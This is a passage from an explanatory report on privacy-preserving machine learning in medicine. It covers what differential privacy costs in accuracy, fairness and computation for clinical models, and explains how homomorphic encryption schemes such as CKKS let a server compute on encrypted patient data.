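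Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, tested whether attackers could exploit the gap. They trained models with and without a planted record and measured how well an attacker could tell them apart. When the stated ε was 1, the attack showed that the actual ε was at least 3.46 with batches of 100 and at least 0.96 with batches of 1,000. Some faulty ways of shuffling leaked up to ten times the stated guarantee. The results show that the stated ε can be false, but not that published clinical models are easy to attack, because the attackers had more access than an outsider querying a hospital's classifier would have.

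Ordinary testing won't reveal this kind of error. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's software library for private training, warns that a faulty privacy mechanism often improves training because the model learns from data that the noise should have hidden.

Large companies have had a practical reason to shuffle, because picking random records from a dataset too big for memory is slow. Hospitals rarely have this problem. The more than 224,000 films in CheXpert take up about 11 gigabytes when shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, and that fits in the memory of an ordinary server. Batches of varying size can also slow down some software, but programmers can pad them with dummy films that have no effect on the model.

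### Memory and time

Ordinary training needs only the average gradient across films, which graphics processors calculate very efficiently, but DP-SGD needs the length of each film's gradient. One gradient takes about 350 megabytes for a model with 86.6 million parameters. Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning* that the largest batch such a model could process at once on a 40-gigabyte graphics processor fell from 268 images in ordinary training to 35 with DP-SGD.

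This does not prevent large batches. The software can process 25,000 images in small groups, add up their clipped gradients and add the noise once at the end. It does make training slower, and programmers have found several ways to recover the lost speed:

- Ghost clipping works out the length of each gradient from quantities that training already produces, without storing the gradient itself. It then makes a second pass to compute the clipped sum. In the same test, it raised the largest batch back to 257.
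- *FlashDP* (2025) combines calculating, measuring and clipping the gradients into a single operation, to avoid both the storage and the repeated work.
- *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) estimates the lengths from random projections, which takes less calculation than measuring them exactly.

McKenna, Andrew and colleagues object that ghost clipping needs special code for each type of network layer, and that checking this code takes considerable expertise. Their library instead lets the user choose how many examples to process at once. They measured training speed on one 12-gigabyte graphics card, using artificial data and models with about 1 million to 100 million parameters. The table compares each privacy library with ordinary training in the same programming framework.

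| Type of model | Slowdown with JAX-Privacy | Slowdown with Opacus |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (images) | 2.0 to 2.4 times | 5.6 to 10.5 times |
| Transformer (sequences) | 1.3 to 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| State space model (sequences) | 1.0 to 1.2 times | 5.2 to 7.0 times |

(The Opacus figures for the two sequence models cover only the small and medium sizes.)

The slowdown affects medical imaging most, because most private imaging studies use convolutional networks. A slowdown of two to ten times is still manageable for most hospital models. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) timed private training steps on a small network of 2.7 million parameters at about half a second each for a batch of 2,048, so 10,000 steps would take under an hour and a half on one processor.

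Private training takes longer per example and also tends to need larger batches and more steps. One chest X-ray study, *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, went through 153,502 films 150 times for each privacy budget it tested. At about 128 films per step, that is some 180,000 steps.

### Tuning uses up the budget too

A developer has to choose C, the batch size, the step size and the number of steps, usually by training the model several times and keeping the best version. Every run on the patients' data adds to their total privacy loss, including the runs the developer discards. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) chose among seven clipping lengths, three batch sizes and three step sizes for one part of its method. Trying every combination would take 63 runs. If each run had ε = 1, simple addition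 would give a total of 63. A better accounting method would give a lower total, but still more than 1.

The same study tuned its chest X-ray classifiers only once, on detecting a collapsed area of lung at ε = 1, then kept the settings for all 14 diagnostic tasks and three privacy budgets. A hospital could also tune on public X-rays without using any of its own patients' privacy budget.

*Efficient Privacy-Utility Optimization for Differentially Private Deep Learning Application to Medical Diagnosis* (2025) compared four automatic search methods, one of which found a setting with ε = 0.293. An ε like this covers a single training run, so the combined ε is higher if the search tried many settings on the same patients.

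Choosing when to stop training raises a similar problem. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues allowed up to ε = 1 and kept the version of the model that scored best on validation films. On their smallest dataset, the best version came early, and they report ε = 0.2 for it. But they chose it by comparing it with later versions, which had used more of the privacy budget, so ε = 1 is the safer figure for the patients.

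### Starting from a trained model

An X-ray classifier has to recognise edges, ribs and the outline of a heart before it can recognise pneumonia. Like most of what it has to learn, these features are not specific to the hospital's own patients, so it can learn them first from public images, which is called pretraining. The model then has less to learn during the noisy, private training that follows, called fine-tuning.

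Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared several starting points for training at ε ≤ 1. Models pretrained on chest X-rays took an average of 18.6 passes through the data to reach their best version. Models pretrained on everyday photographs took 39.4, and models that started from random parameters took 38.4 and hardly learned anything. Training for fewer steps saves computing time and, if the developer plans for it in advance, part of the privacy budget.

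Pretraining also makes it possible to train fewer parameters. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, so training only 1% of them cuts it to a tenth. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained network and trains small additional matrices alongside it. In 11 of 12 comparisons in the same study, LoRA gave better accuracy than training every parameter. The exception was a model that had not been pretrained, so its frozen parameters weren't useful.

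Public chest X-rays also come from patients. Fine-tuning with differential privacy does not protect the people in the pretraining data, and the finished model may still reveal something about them. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore also pretrained a model with DP-SGD on MIMIC-CXR, a large research collection, at ε = 7.93. This reduced accuracy somewhat, but at the strictest privacy budget the model still did better than those pretrained on photographs. The approach is promising, although an ε of 7.93 is a weak guarantee when measured by how much it could improve an attacker's odds.

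### Teachers instead of noisy gradients

PATE, the method in which many "teacher" models vote on the labels of public films, avoids most of these computing problems. The teachers train in the ordinary way, without clipping or separate gradients, and the privacy cost depends on how many films they label. According to *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), which introduced the method, labelling T films with Laplace noise of scale 1/γ gives

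ε = 4Tγ² + 2γ√(2T ln(1/δ))

With γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001, releasing 100 labels gives an ε of about 5.8, and releasing 1,000 gives about 25. A more careful method of privacy accounting lowers both figures. The noise added to each vote count has a scale of 20 votes, so the hospital needs a few hundred teachers for the majority label to stay ahead once the noise is added. If 50,000 patients are divided among 250 teachers, each teacher trains on only 200, which is very few for learning to read X-rays. PATE is therefore better suited to simple tasks with plenty of data.

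### The price at scale

The largest test of private training so far is VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in 2025 and trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 with a δ of about one in nine billion. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips, with σ = 0.614 and about 518,000 text sequences in each batch. By the earlier arithmetic, a batch that large keeps the noise to about 4% of the largest possible signal. Google also used random sampling, which required padding that added less than 2% to the batch.

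The privacy protection appears to work. When Sinha and colleagues gave the model the beginnings of about a million training passages, they found no case in which it continued with the original text, but every earlier non-private Gemma model had done so at a detectable rate. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so someone who wrote many of the training documents has much weaker protection.

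VaultGemma performs roughly as well as non-private models from five years earlier. It answered 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size, and 6% for the older GPT-2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of the models' writing about science was factually supported. VaultGemma scored 39.5%, about the same as GPT-2, and Gemma 3 scored 50.4%. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe, so these comparisons somewhat overstate how much differential privacy reduces performance.

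More computing power may not close the gap. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at many noise levels, then predicted how best to use a given amount of computing. The best private model was usually at most a tenth the size of the best non-private one. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, computing beyond about 10²⁰ operations brought almost no improvement. To train a billion-parameter model well, they suggest data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and about 10²³ operations.

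No hospital network has a billion patients. These predictions are for language models trained from scratch, and McKenna, Huang and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work, so the predictions don't set a limit for an X-ray classifier that starts from a pretrained network. However, the relationship between noise, ε and the number of people is the same for any kind of data, and it is harder for a hospital to find more patients with a rare disease than to rent more processors.

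## How much accuracy is lost, and by which patients

The amount of accuracy that clinical models lose to differential privacy varies widely by task. In a review of 74 studies, Mohammadi and colleagues found that most models with ε between about 5 and 10 stayed close to the accuracy of versions trained without privacy, but many with ε near 1 fell well below it. A model that reads brain waves and movement sensors was 98.7% accurate at ε = 1, compared with 99.3% without privacy. The accuracy of a model that classifies skin photographs dropped from 69.1% without privacy to 61.2% at ε = 10 and 43% at ε = 3.

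The review describes an ε of 5 to 10 as strong privacy, but ε = 8 barely limits how sure an attacker can become that a patient's data was used. Many of the reassuring results therefore come with weak privacy guarantees. The results are also hard to compare because the studies use different scores and often leave out δ. Some of the variation is probably chance. One study of tissue slides reported 81% accuracy at ε = 2.9 and 78% at ε = 10, although the weaker guarantee at ε = 10 needs less noise and should have given the better model.

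### Images

Most imaging studies report an AUC. For a diagnostic model, this is the probability that a random image with the condition gets a higher score than a random image without it.

Researchers in Aachen and Munich pretrained a network of 4.9 million parameters on public chest X-rays, then trained it on other chest X-rays (*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, 2024). They also trained a three-dimensional version, without pretraining, to find pancreatic cancer on CT scans. Yang, Zhong and colleagues took a transformer pretrained on everyday photographs and trained only its last layer to recognise malignant breast lumps (*Impact of differential privacy on breast ultrasound image classification performance*, 2025).

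| Task | Data | Unit protected | δ | AUC without privacy | AUC at ε of 8 to 10 | AUC at ε of about 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight findings on chest X-rays | 193,311 films from 45,016 patients | Film | 0.000006 | 0.897 | 0.874 | 0.850 |
| Pancreatic cancer on CT | 1,625 scans, one per patient | Patient | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.956 |
| Malignant lumps on ultrasound | 2,149 images | Image | 0.00001 | 0.992 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

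The chest X-ray model still reached an AUC of 0.831 at ε = 0.29 per film. However, patients in that dataset have 4.3 films each on average, so the typical patient's ε is about 1.2, or about 34 when the per-film ε is 7.89. The CT study's guarantee covers whole patients, but its δ is large, at about 1/975 for a training set of 975 patients.

Yang and colleagues recommend ε = 1 with δ = 0.1 as a compromise for clinical use. This setting raises the AUC from 0.784 to 0.916 according to their results section, or to 0.941 according to their abstract. With 1,504 training images, δ = 0.1 would allow a method that published about 150 of them in full. Accuracy improves because the setting gives up most of the privacy guarantee, so hospitals should not copy it.

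Models trained on small datasets lose the most accuracy. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, scored classifiers with a correlation coefficient that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. On a large collection of medical scans, the score fell from 0.72 without privacy to 0.65 at ε = 1. On about 10,000 skin photographs, it fell from 0.52 to 0.16 at the same ε, and recovered only to 0.43 at ε = 20. They also trained a network on a small set of scans to outline livers and liver tumours, and measured the overlap with the correct outlines. At ε = 20, the overlap fell from 0.92 to 0.79 for livers and from 0.28 to 0.06 for tumours, which are smaller and more varied. The losses disappeared only when ε reached a billion, which gives no meaningful mathematical guarantee, although the noise may still hinder some attacks.

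Later work showed how much the 2024 chest X-ray result depended on the model's pretraining. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used 591,884 films from five datasets. Four of the datasets identify the patients, about 210,000 in total, but the privacy guarantee again covers single films rather than whole patients. With pretraining on chest X-rays, the average AUC fell from 0.871 without privacy to 0.821 at ε ≤ 1. With pretraining on labelled photographs, it fell from 0.846 to 0.668. The difference was largest for the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training films. Its AUC fell from 0.943 to 0.905 with X-ray pretraining and from 0.885 to 0.594 with photograph pretraining.

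Training only small added matrices (LoRA) roughly halved the remaining loss of accuracy on the two datasets where the researchers tried it. They also tested models on X-rays from hospitals that had contributed no training data. With privacy at ε ≤ 1, the model pretrained on X-rays averaged 0.765 at these hospitals, while pretrained models without privacy averaged between 0.785 and 0.803. Privacy therefore reduced accuracy less at new hospitals than at familiar ones, because the models without privacy also did worse at new hospitals.

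### Heart traces

The accuracy lost on electrocardiograms depends strongly on the size of the model. Orabe, Vasankari and colleagues (2026), in *Securing deep learning models with differential privacy for cardiovascular disease prediction*, trained several models on recordings from a number of hospitals. At ε = 10, the average AUC of a network with 8.81 million parameters fell from 0.90 to 0.79. When they cut the network to 142,934 parameters, the private version reached 0.87, which was 0.03 below its score without privacy. Because it has fewer parameters, the smaller network receives about an eighth as much noise. A transformer did worst, with its AUC falling from 0.88 to 0.64.

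In their study of how memorisation affects returning patients, Knolle and colleagues tested differential privacy on two larger collections of heart traces, one from 161,332 patients and the other from 1.8 million. They trained a network with 1.9 million parameters at four values of ε from 1 to 1,000, with δ set to one divided by the number of training records. Diagnostic accuracy fell as ε became smaller.

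Memorisation still changed the predictions for a substantial share of patients' later records when the guarantee covered single traces, even at ε = 1. With a guarantee covering whole patients, memorisation changed the predictions for at most two later records in either collection, even at ε = 1,000. The researchers protected whole patients by keeping only each person's most recent trace, which reduced the smaller collection from 475,512 training records to 146,332. Some of the lost accuracy therefore came from discarding data, and they expect that better methods could recover part of it. Memorisation also made models more likely to miss a returning patient's new condition, so noise can prevent some missed diagnoses as well as cause them.

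### Health records and clinical text

Private training on health records often lowers one accuracy score slightly and another a lot. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), it barely changed the AUC of a model that predicts which patients will die, but clearly lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of deaths the model predicts with the share of its predicted deaths that are correct. Training also took 4.1 times as long.

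The two scores can lead to different conclusions when the outcome is rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients die, and a model correctly flags 400 of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the survivors. It raises 950 false alarms, and 30% of its alarms are correct. If noise increases the false alarm rate to 12%, the AUC barely changes, but the model raises 190 more false alarms and only 26% of its alarms are correct. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would not see the extra work these false alarms create for its staff.

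The review by Mohammadi and colleagues includes a study of tabular patient data in which the AUC fell from 0.98 without differential privacy to 0.92 at ε = 10 and 0.70 at ε = 1. Some developers respond by choosing a larger ε. *A robust framework for secure cardiovascular risk prediction* (Tertulino and Alencar, 2026) uses an ε of about 13.4 for a federated model of heart disease. The server keeps a running average of the hospitals' noisy updates, which cancels out some of the noise between rounds. The model reached an F1 score of 0.78, against 0.84 without differential privacy.

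At ε = 13.4, differential privacy allows an attacker's odds of guessing correctly to rise about 660,000-fold, so it guarantees almost no protection. The patient records were also synthetic, generated to resemble those in well-known heart studies. The experiment is a reasonable test of the software's design, but it doesn't show how accurate such a model would be for real patients.

Some of the largest accuracy losses occur with clinical text. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) compared ways to train models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital notes. Without privacy, the F1 score was 0.52. The best private method, in which a small model learns from another model's answers, reached 0.33 at ε = 6 and δ = 0.00001. With this many missed or wrong codes, a person would need to check most of the model's output.

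### Why rare cases lose more

Clipping and noise both reduce accuracy more for unusual patients. Suppose the developers of the X-ray network clip each film's gradient to a maximum length of 1. The model classifies ordinary films well, so their gradients are short, perhaps 0.8, and clipping leaves them unchanged. A film with a rare finding that the model misclassifies might have a gradient of length 10, and clipping removes nine tenths of it. In ordinary training, long gradients help offset the small number of rare films. Developers often give rare findings extra weight for the same purpose, but clipping cancels any weight that takes the gradient past the limit.

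The noise then hides much of the signal that remains. In a batch of 1,000 films, a finding present on half of them can push the model by up to 500 in the direction that helps recognise it, while a finding present on 1% can push it by at most 10. With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in either direction has a typical size of 1, so the rare finding's signal is 50 times weaker relative to the noise. Noise partly cancels out over many steps, so the rare finding could stand out as clearly after 2,500 times as many steps, but every step uses more of the privacy budget.

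Rarity can explain only part of the accuracy lost in Orabe and colleagues' heart-trace results. At ε = 10, AUC fell by at most 0.01 for the four most common conditions and by much more for many of the rarer ones. But it fell by 0.28 for a condition found in 3.10% of the data and by only 0.10 for one found in 1.19%.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how hard a condition is to recognise. In the 2024 chest X-ray study, the loss was larger for findings that the model without privacy already detected less accurately, and it had almost no correlation with the number of examples of each finding. At ε = 7.89, AUC fell by 0.038 for lung congestion and by 0.016 for fluid around the right lung, although each appeared on 3,275 test films. Subtle findings probably produce weaker and less consistent gradients, which noise can hide even when the finding is common.

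### Age and sex

Few researchers have checked whether privacy protection reduces accuracy more for some groups of patients than for others. Mohammadi and colleagues found only five studies that did so among the 74 they reviewed. In one of these, on speech disorders, private training worked less well for some age groups than for others.

The 2024 chest X-ray study concluded that private training largely did not increase discrimination by age or sex. Patients under 30 were the smallest age group, yet the model was most accurate for them at every ε, probably because their X-rays are easier to read. Women were also a minority in the data, and the model did slightly better for them than for men.

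However, the study's own figures show a wider age gap at the strictest privacy setting. Training at ε = 0.29 instead of without privacy lowered the AUC from 0.916 to 0.865 for patients under 30, and from 0.882 to 0.813 for those aged 80 or over. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.035 without privacy to 0.042 at ε = 7.89 and 0.052 at ε = 0.29. The effect was larger in the CT data, which has far fewer patients. Without privacy, accuracy for the second-oldest quarter of patients was 0.3 percentage points below that of the comparison group, and at ε = 0.29 it was 9.5 points below. That quarter contained only 79 test patients, so the exact figure is uncertain.

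Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. With pretraining on chest X-rays, the average gap between the best and worst age groups grew slightly, from 0.039 to 0.044 at ε ≤ 1. With pretraining on labelled photographs, it shrank from 0.066 to 0.062, but only because accuracy had collapsed for everyone. The narrowest gap, 0.036, was in a model without pretraining that was close to guessing for every group.

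A narrow gap is therefore poor evidence that a model works well for patients. The AUC of the worst-served group is more informative. At ε ≤ 1, it was 0.782 with pretraining on X-rays and 0.613 with pretraining on labelled photographs. The worst-served group was usually patients aged 70 or over. The researchers could not compare ethnic groups because their data did not include ethnicity.

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. With many patients and suitable pretraining, differential privacy widened accuracy gaps between age groups by one or two percentage points. The evidence for larger harm comes from small datasets and rare conditions. A hospital that serves a small minority population could have both, and an average over all its patients would hide any resulting harm.

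### Private synthetic records

Instead of training a classifier with noise, a hospital could train a generator with differential privacy and share the artificial records it produces. Anyone could then train models on those records without using more of the privacy budget, because post-processing doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. For tables of patient data, one common method counts how often small combinations of values occur, such as an age group with a diagnosis, then adds noise to the counts and generates records that match the noisy counts. The noise distorts small counts most, so the records are less accurate for rare combinations.

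Medical results with private synthetic data have been rather poor so far. In one study in the review by Mohammadi and colleagues, the AUC for synthetic health records was 0.80 without privacy, 0.68 at ε = 10 and 0.66 at ε = 1. In the comparison of methods for assigning diagnosis codes, models trained on private synthetic text had an F1 score of about 0.22 at ε = 6, a third lower than that of the best private method.

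Developers can try to correct unfairness after they generate the records. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, compared ways to do so before, during and after training a classifier. They found that privacy protection alone can reduce both accuracy and fairness, and that later corrections can restore some of the fairness. Giving more weight to disadvantaged groups before training worked reliably but often reduced accuracy. Adjusting the finished model's decisions tended to balance fairness and accuracy better.

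None of the paper's four datasets is medical. Two concern income, one concerns reoffending, and one is artificial. The tests covered only yes-or-no predictions and comparisons between two groups. A hospital could use the same corrections, but adjusting decisions can't restore information about a rare disease that the noise has removed.

### Warfarin doses

Too little warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause dangerous bleeding. The right dose depends partly on the patient's genes. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues studied models that suggest a dose from a patient's genes, age and other details. They first showed that an attacker who had such a model and knew a patient's dose and some other details could guess the patient's genetic variants.

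Differential privacy stopped the attack when ε was small enough. The researchers then simulated patients taking the doses the private models suggested, including how their blood would clot, and estimated how many would have strokes, bleed or die. The risk of all three rose at the values of ε that stopped the attack. Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that the methods of the time failed to balance privacy and usefulness. In *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, an article from the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery, a co-author describes the study as one of the first to examine the consequences of differential privacy in a clinical setting.

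No real patient received these doses, and the size of the harm depends on the simulation's assumptions. The models were simple regressions with privacy methods older than DP-SGD, so the results do not show how a modern dosing model would perform. The attack relied partly on the link between genes and doses in the whole population, and noise can hide that link only by making the model worse at choosing doses.

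The study is still a useful warning because it measured harm to patients, while most later studies measure only accuracy. A small average dosing error can be dangerous if a few patients receive far too much. The risk is greatest when a doctor follows the model's suggestion without checking it independently.

### Missed diagnoses per 10,000 patients

The chest X-ray results of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues make it possible to estimate how many diagnoses a private model would miss. Suppose 10,000 patients each have one X-ray, 10% of them have a particular condition, and nobody checks the model's answers. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model correctly flags, so

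missed diagnoses = 10,000 × 10% × (1 − sensitivity)

For the model pretrained on chest X-rays, average sensitivity fell from 81.0% without differential privacy to 77.9% at ε ≤ 1. Among 1,000 patients with the condition, the private model would miss 221 instead of 190. The share of patients without the condition who were correctly cleared fell from 78.1% to 72.1%, which adds 540 false alarms among 9,000 such patients. The same calculation gives much larger numbers for models pretrained on photographs.

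| Pretraining | Missed without privacy | Missed at ε ≤ 1 | Extra missed diagnoses | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 190 | 221 | 31 | 540 |
| Photographs without labels | 224 | 271 | 47 | 1,287 |
| Photographs with labels | 213 | 334 | 121 | 1,476 |

The figure of 31 understates the loss of accuracy, because the private model also raises more false alarms, which keeps the number of missed patients down. If a hospital adjusted the threshold to give the same number of false alarms as without privacy, sensitivity would fall to about 72%, assuming the model's scores for patients with and without the condition follow bell curves of equal width. The model would then miss about 281 patients, 91 more than without privacy.

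The numbers also depend on how common the condition is. If only 1% of patients have it, the extra missed diagnoses at the study's own thresholds fall from 31 to about 3, while the extra false alarms rise to 594. The sensitivities are averages over five datasets and five labels, one of them "no finding", so the loss for a particular disease could be much larger or smaller. A radiologist who also reads every film would catch some of the missed cases, but might come to trust the model and overlook others.

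## How homomorphic encryption computes on data the server cannot read

Homomorphic encryption avoids most of the accuracy loss that comes with differential privacy because it leaves the model almost unchanged. It instead hides each patient's data from the server that runs the model. The server adds and multiplies encrypted numbers without the key, which stays with the hospital.

### Hiding a number under a small error

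Suppose the hospital wants to encrypt a blood sugar reading of 5. Its secret key is the number 7, and all its arithmetic wraps around at 1,000,000, as a clock wraps around at 12. This limit is the modulus, q. The hospital multiplies the reading by a scale of 100, picks a large random number a and a small random error e, and computes

b = a · s + 100 · m + e (mod q)

where s is the key and m the reading. With a = 154,321 and e = 3, b comes to 80,750, and the ciphertext is the pair (154,321, 80,750). To decrypt it, the hospital subtracts a · s from b, which leaves 503. Dividing by 100 gives 5.03, which rounds to 5.

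An attacker would quickly guess a key of 7, so real keys consist of thousands of numbers. Without the error, even those keys would be easy to find, because every ciphertext whose message the attacker knew would give an exact linear equation for the key, and a computer can solve thousands of such equations. Boddeti, in *Encrypted Machine Learning*, notes that small errors alone would not stop the attacker, who could look for the key that fits best, as in ordinary regression. Finding the key becomes hard when the errors are combined with the wrapping around, a problem cryptographers call learning with errors.

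Most practical schemes rely on ring-LWE, a version of the learning with errors (LWE) problem that uses polynomials with thousands of coefficients in place of single numbers. One ciphertext can then hold thousands of numbers in separate slots, and each addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once.

### Adding and multiplying ciphertexts

The hospital encrypts a second reading, 7, with a = 382,600 and e = −2, which gives (382,600, 678,898). The server adds the two ciphertexts part by part and gets (536,921, 759,648). When the hospital decrypts this with the same key, it gets 1,201, or 12.01. The extra 1 in 1,201 is the sum of the two errors.

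For multiplication, the server needs a ciphertext that decrypts to the product of the two hidden values. Each hidden value is b − a · s, so their product is

(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s²

The server has every a and b, so it can calculate b₁b₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ and a₁a₂ without s. The result is a ciphertext with three parts instead of the usual two. To complete the multiplication, the server reduces it to two parts using an evaluation key that the hospital supplies in advance. The key contains an encrypted form of s² and does not let the server decrypt the data.

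The hidden value is now 503 × 698 = 351,094. The scale is now 100 × 100, so this stands for 35.11, while the correct answer is 35. The error has grown from 3 to 1,094 because multiplying the hidden values also multiplies each error by the other message. But relative to the message, the error is only about 0.3%, compared with 0.6% for the first reading and 0.3% for the second, because the two original errors have opposite signs and partly cancel. Cheon, Kim and colleagues show in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers* that the relative error of a product is at most about the sum of the relative errors of the two inputs.

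### Levels, rescaling and bootstrapping

Another multiplication would push the hidden value far past 1,000,000, where it would wrap around and become meaningless. The server first rescales by dividing both the ciphertext and the modulus by 100. The hidden value becomes about 3,511, which is 35.11 at the original scale of 100, but the modulus is now only 10,000. Multiplying by 5 again would produce about 1.8 million, which exceeds the modulus, so this ciphertext can't be multiplied again.

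Real systems start with a much larger modulus made of several prime numbers, and each rescaling removes one. The number of primes that can be removed sets the number of levels, which is how many multiplications can be done in sequence. Additions use no levels, and multiplications that don't depend on each other can share one. The server can compute x¹⁶ in four levels by squaring four times. Cheon and colleagues show that with rescaling, the number of digits in the modulus grows in proportion to the number of levels instead of exponentially.

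More levels require a larger modulus, which makes the key easier to attack unless the polynomials also get longer. Longer polynomials make ciphertexts bigger and arithmetic slower.

When the levels run out, the server can refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping, which Craig Gentry introduced in 2009. Decryption is a calculation, so the server can do it on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a new ciphertext of the same message with room for more multiplications. Bootstrapping makes calculations of any length possible, but it is slow. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took 63% to 82% of the running time when a leading system classified images with three different networks.

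### Whole numbers, real numbers and look-up tables

| Schemes | What they compute on | Result | Well suited to | Poorly suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFV and BGV | Whole numbers | Exact, up to a set maximum | Counts and cross-tabulations | Fractions and rounding |
| CKKS | Real numbers | Approximate | Regressions and neural networks | Comparisons |
| TFHE | Bits and small whole numbers | Exact | Logic and table look-ups | Long sums with many digits |

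BFV and BGV keep the error apart from the message, so decryption removes the error completely as long as it stays small. CKKS lets the error mix with the last digits of the message and treats it like a rounding error. OpenMined's *CKKS explained, Part 3* gives an example in which adding 2 and 3 might return 4.99 or 5.01. A hospital counting its HIV patients would want an exact scheme, but an error in the fifth decimal place of a pneumonia probability does no harm. Tolerating the error also makes rescaling simple, and CKKS has become the usual choice for machine learning.

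TFHE handles calculations that are difficult in the other schemes, such as checking whether one number is larger than another. It bootstraps after nearly every step, and each bootstrap can also replace the encrypted value with an entry from a table. With a table of 16 entries, for example, the server can apply any function to a whole number from 0 to 15.

### A logistic regression on 16 features

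Suppose a company sells a logistic regression model that predicts heart disease from 16 features, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant c to get a score z, and turns z into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). With CKKS, the hospital and the server follow these steps.

1. The hospital creates its keys. It keeps the secret key and sends the server the evaluation keys.
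2. It puts the patient's 16 features into the first 16 slots of a ciphertext, fills the other slots with zeros and sends it.
3. The server multiplies the ciphertext by its list of 16 weights, which it doesn't need to encrypt. One multiplication produces all 16 products, each in its own slot.
4. The server makes a copy of the ciphertext in which every number has moved eight slots to the left, and adds it to the original. The first slot now holds the sum of products 1 and 9. The server repeats this with moves of four, two and one, after which the first slot holds the sum of all 16 products.
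5. It adds c to get z.
6. It calculates a polynomial that resembles the sigmoid, since CKKS offers only addition and multiplication.
7. It returns the ciphertext, and the hospital decrypts the first slot.

A suitable polynomial for step 6 is

p(z) = 0.5 + 0.197z − 0.004z³

For a patient with z = 1.2, the polynomial gives 73%, while the true sigmoid gives 77%. It stays within about five percentage points for scores between −5 and 5 but fails badly outside that range. At z = 8, it gives a 3% probability of heart disease to a patient who is almost certain to have it. The server can't detect the error because it can't see the score, so the developer has to choose a range wide enough for every patient. A polynomial of higher degree can cover a wider range more accurately, but it needs more levels. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) uses one of degree 16.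 The version above needs only three levels, one for the weights and two for the polynomial.

Haq, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Classification of Medical Tabular Data with Homomorphic Encryption*, tested such models on public breast cancer and heart disease data. They left out step 6 and let the hospital apply the sigmoid after decryption. A yes-or-no answer doesn't require the sigmoid, because the probability is above 50% exactly when z is above zero. Encryption did not change the accuracy on either test set, but the sets were small (114 and 60 patients) and logistic regression is one of the easiest models to encrypt.

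Each ciphertext had 4,096 slots, so one patient's 16 features would leave most of it empty. The hospital could instead pack the features of 256 patients into one ciphertext, and the same multiplication and four rotations would produce all 256 scores.

### Why neural networks are harder

A neural network alternates between weighted sums, which work like steps 3 to 5, and activation functions. Without the activation functions, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. That requires a comparison, which CKKS can't perform directly. A network may also have dozens of layers, and each one uses up levels and passes its errors to the next.

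One solution is to replace each activation with a polynomial. A high-degree polynomial can imitate ReLU closely enough for an existing network, but it uses many levels and therefore requires more bootstrapping. A low-degree polynomial is faster, but the developer has to train the network with it from the start. Kim, Jo and colleagues, in *Privacy Preserving Chest X-ray Classification in Latent Space*, replaced ReLU with ax² + bx + c and let training choose a, b and c. For a 20-layer network that reads compressed chest X-rays, the average AUC fell from 0.890 to 0.880 with the new activations, and to 0.875 when the network ran on encrypted images. Most of this small loss therefore came from changing the network rather than from encryption error.

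TFHE can apply ReLU exactly by looking up each value in a table. However, this takes at least one bootstrapping operation per activation, and an image network can have hundreds of thousands of activations. The developer also has to round the network's weights and intermediate values to small whole numbers.

The hospital can also do part of the computation. In Biswas and colleagues' system, the server calculates a layer's weighted sums on encrypted data and returns them. The hospital decrypts them, applies ReLU, encrypts the results again and sends them back for the next layer. Each encryption starts with a fresh error, so the server never needs to bootstrap. The hospital has to stay online throughout and exchange messages with the server for every layer.

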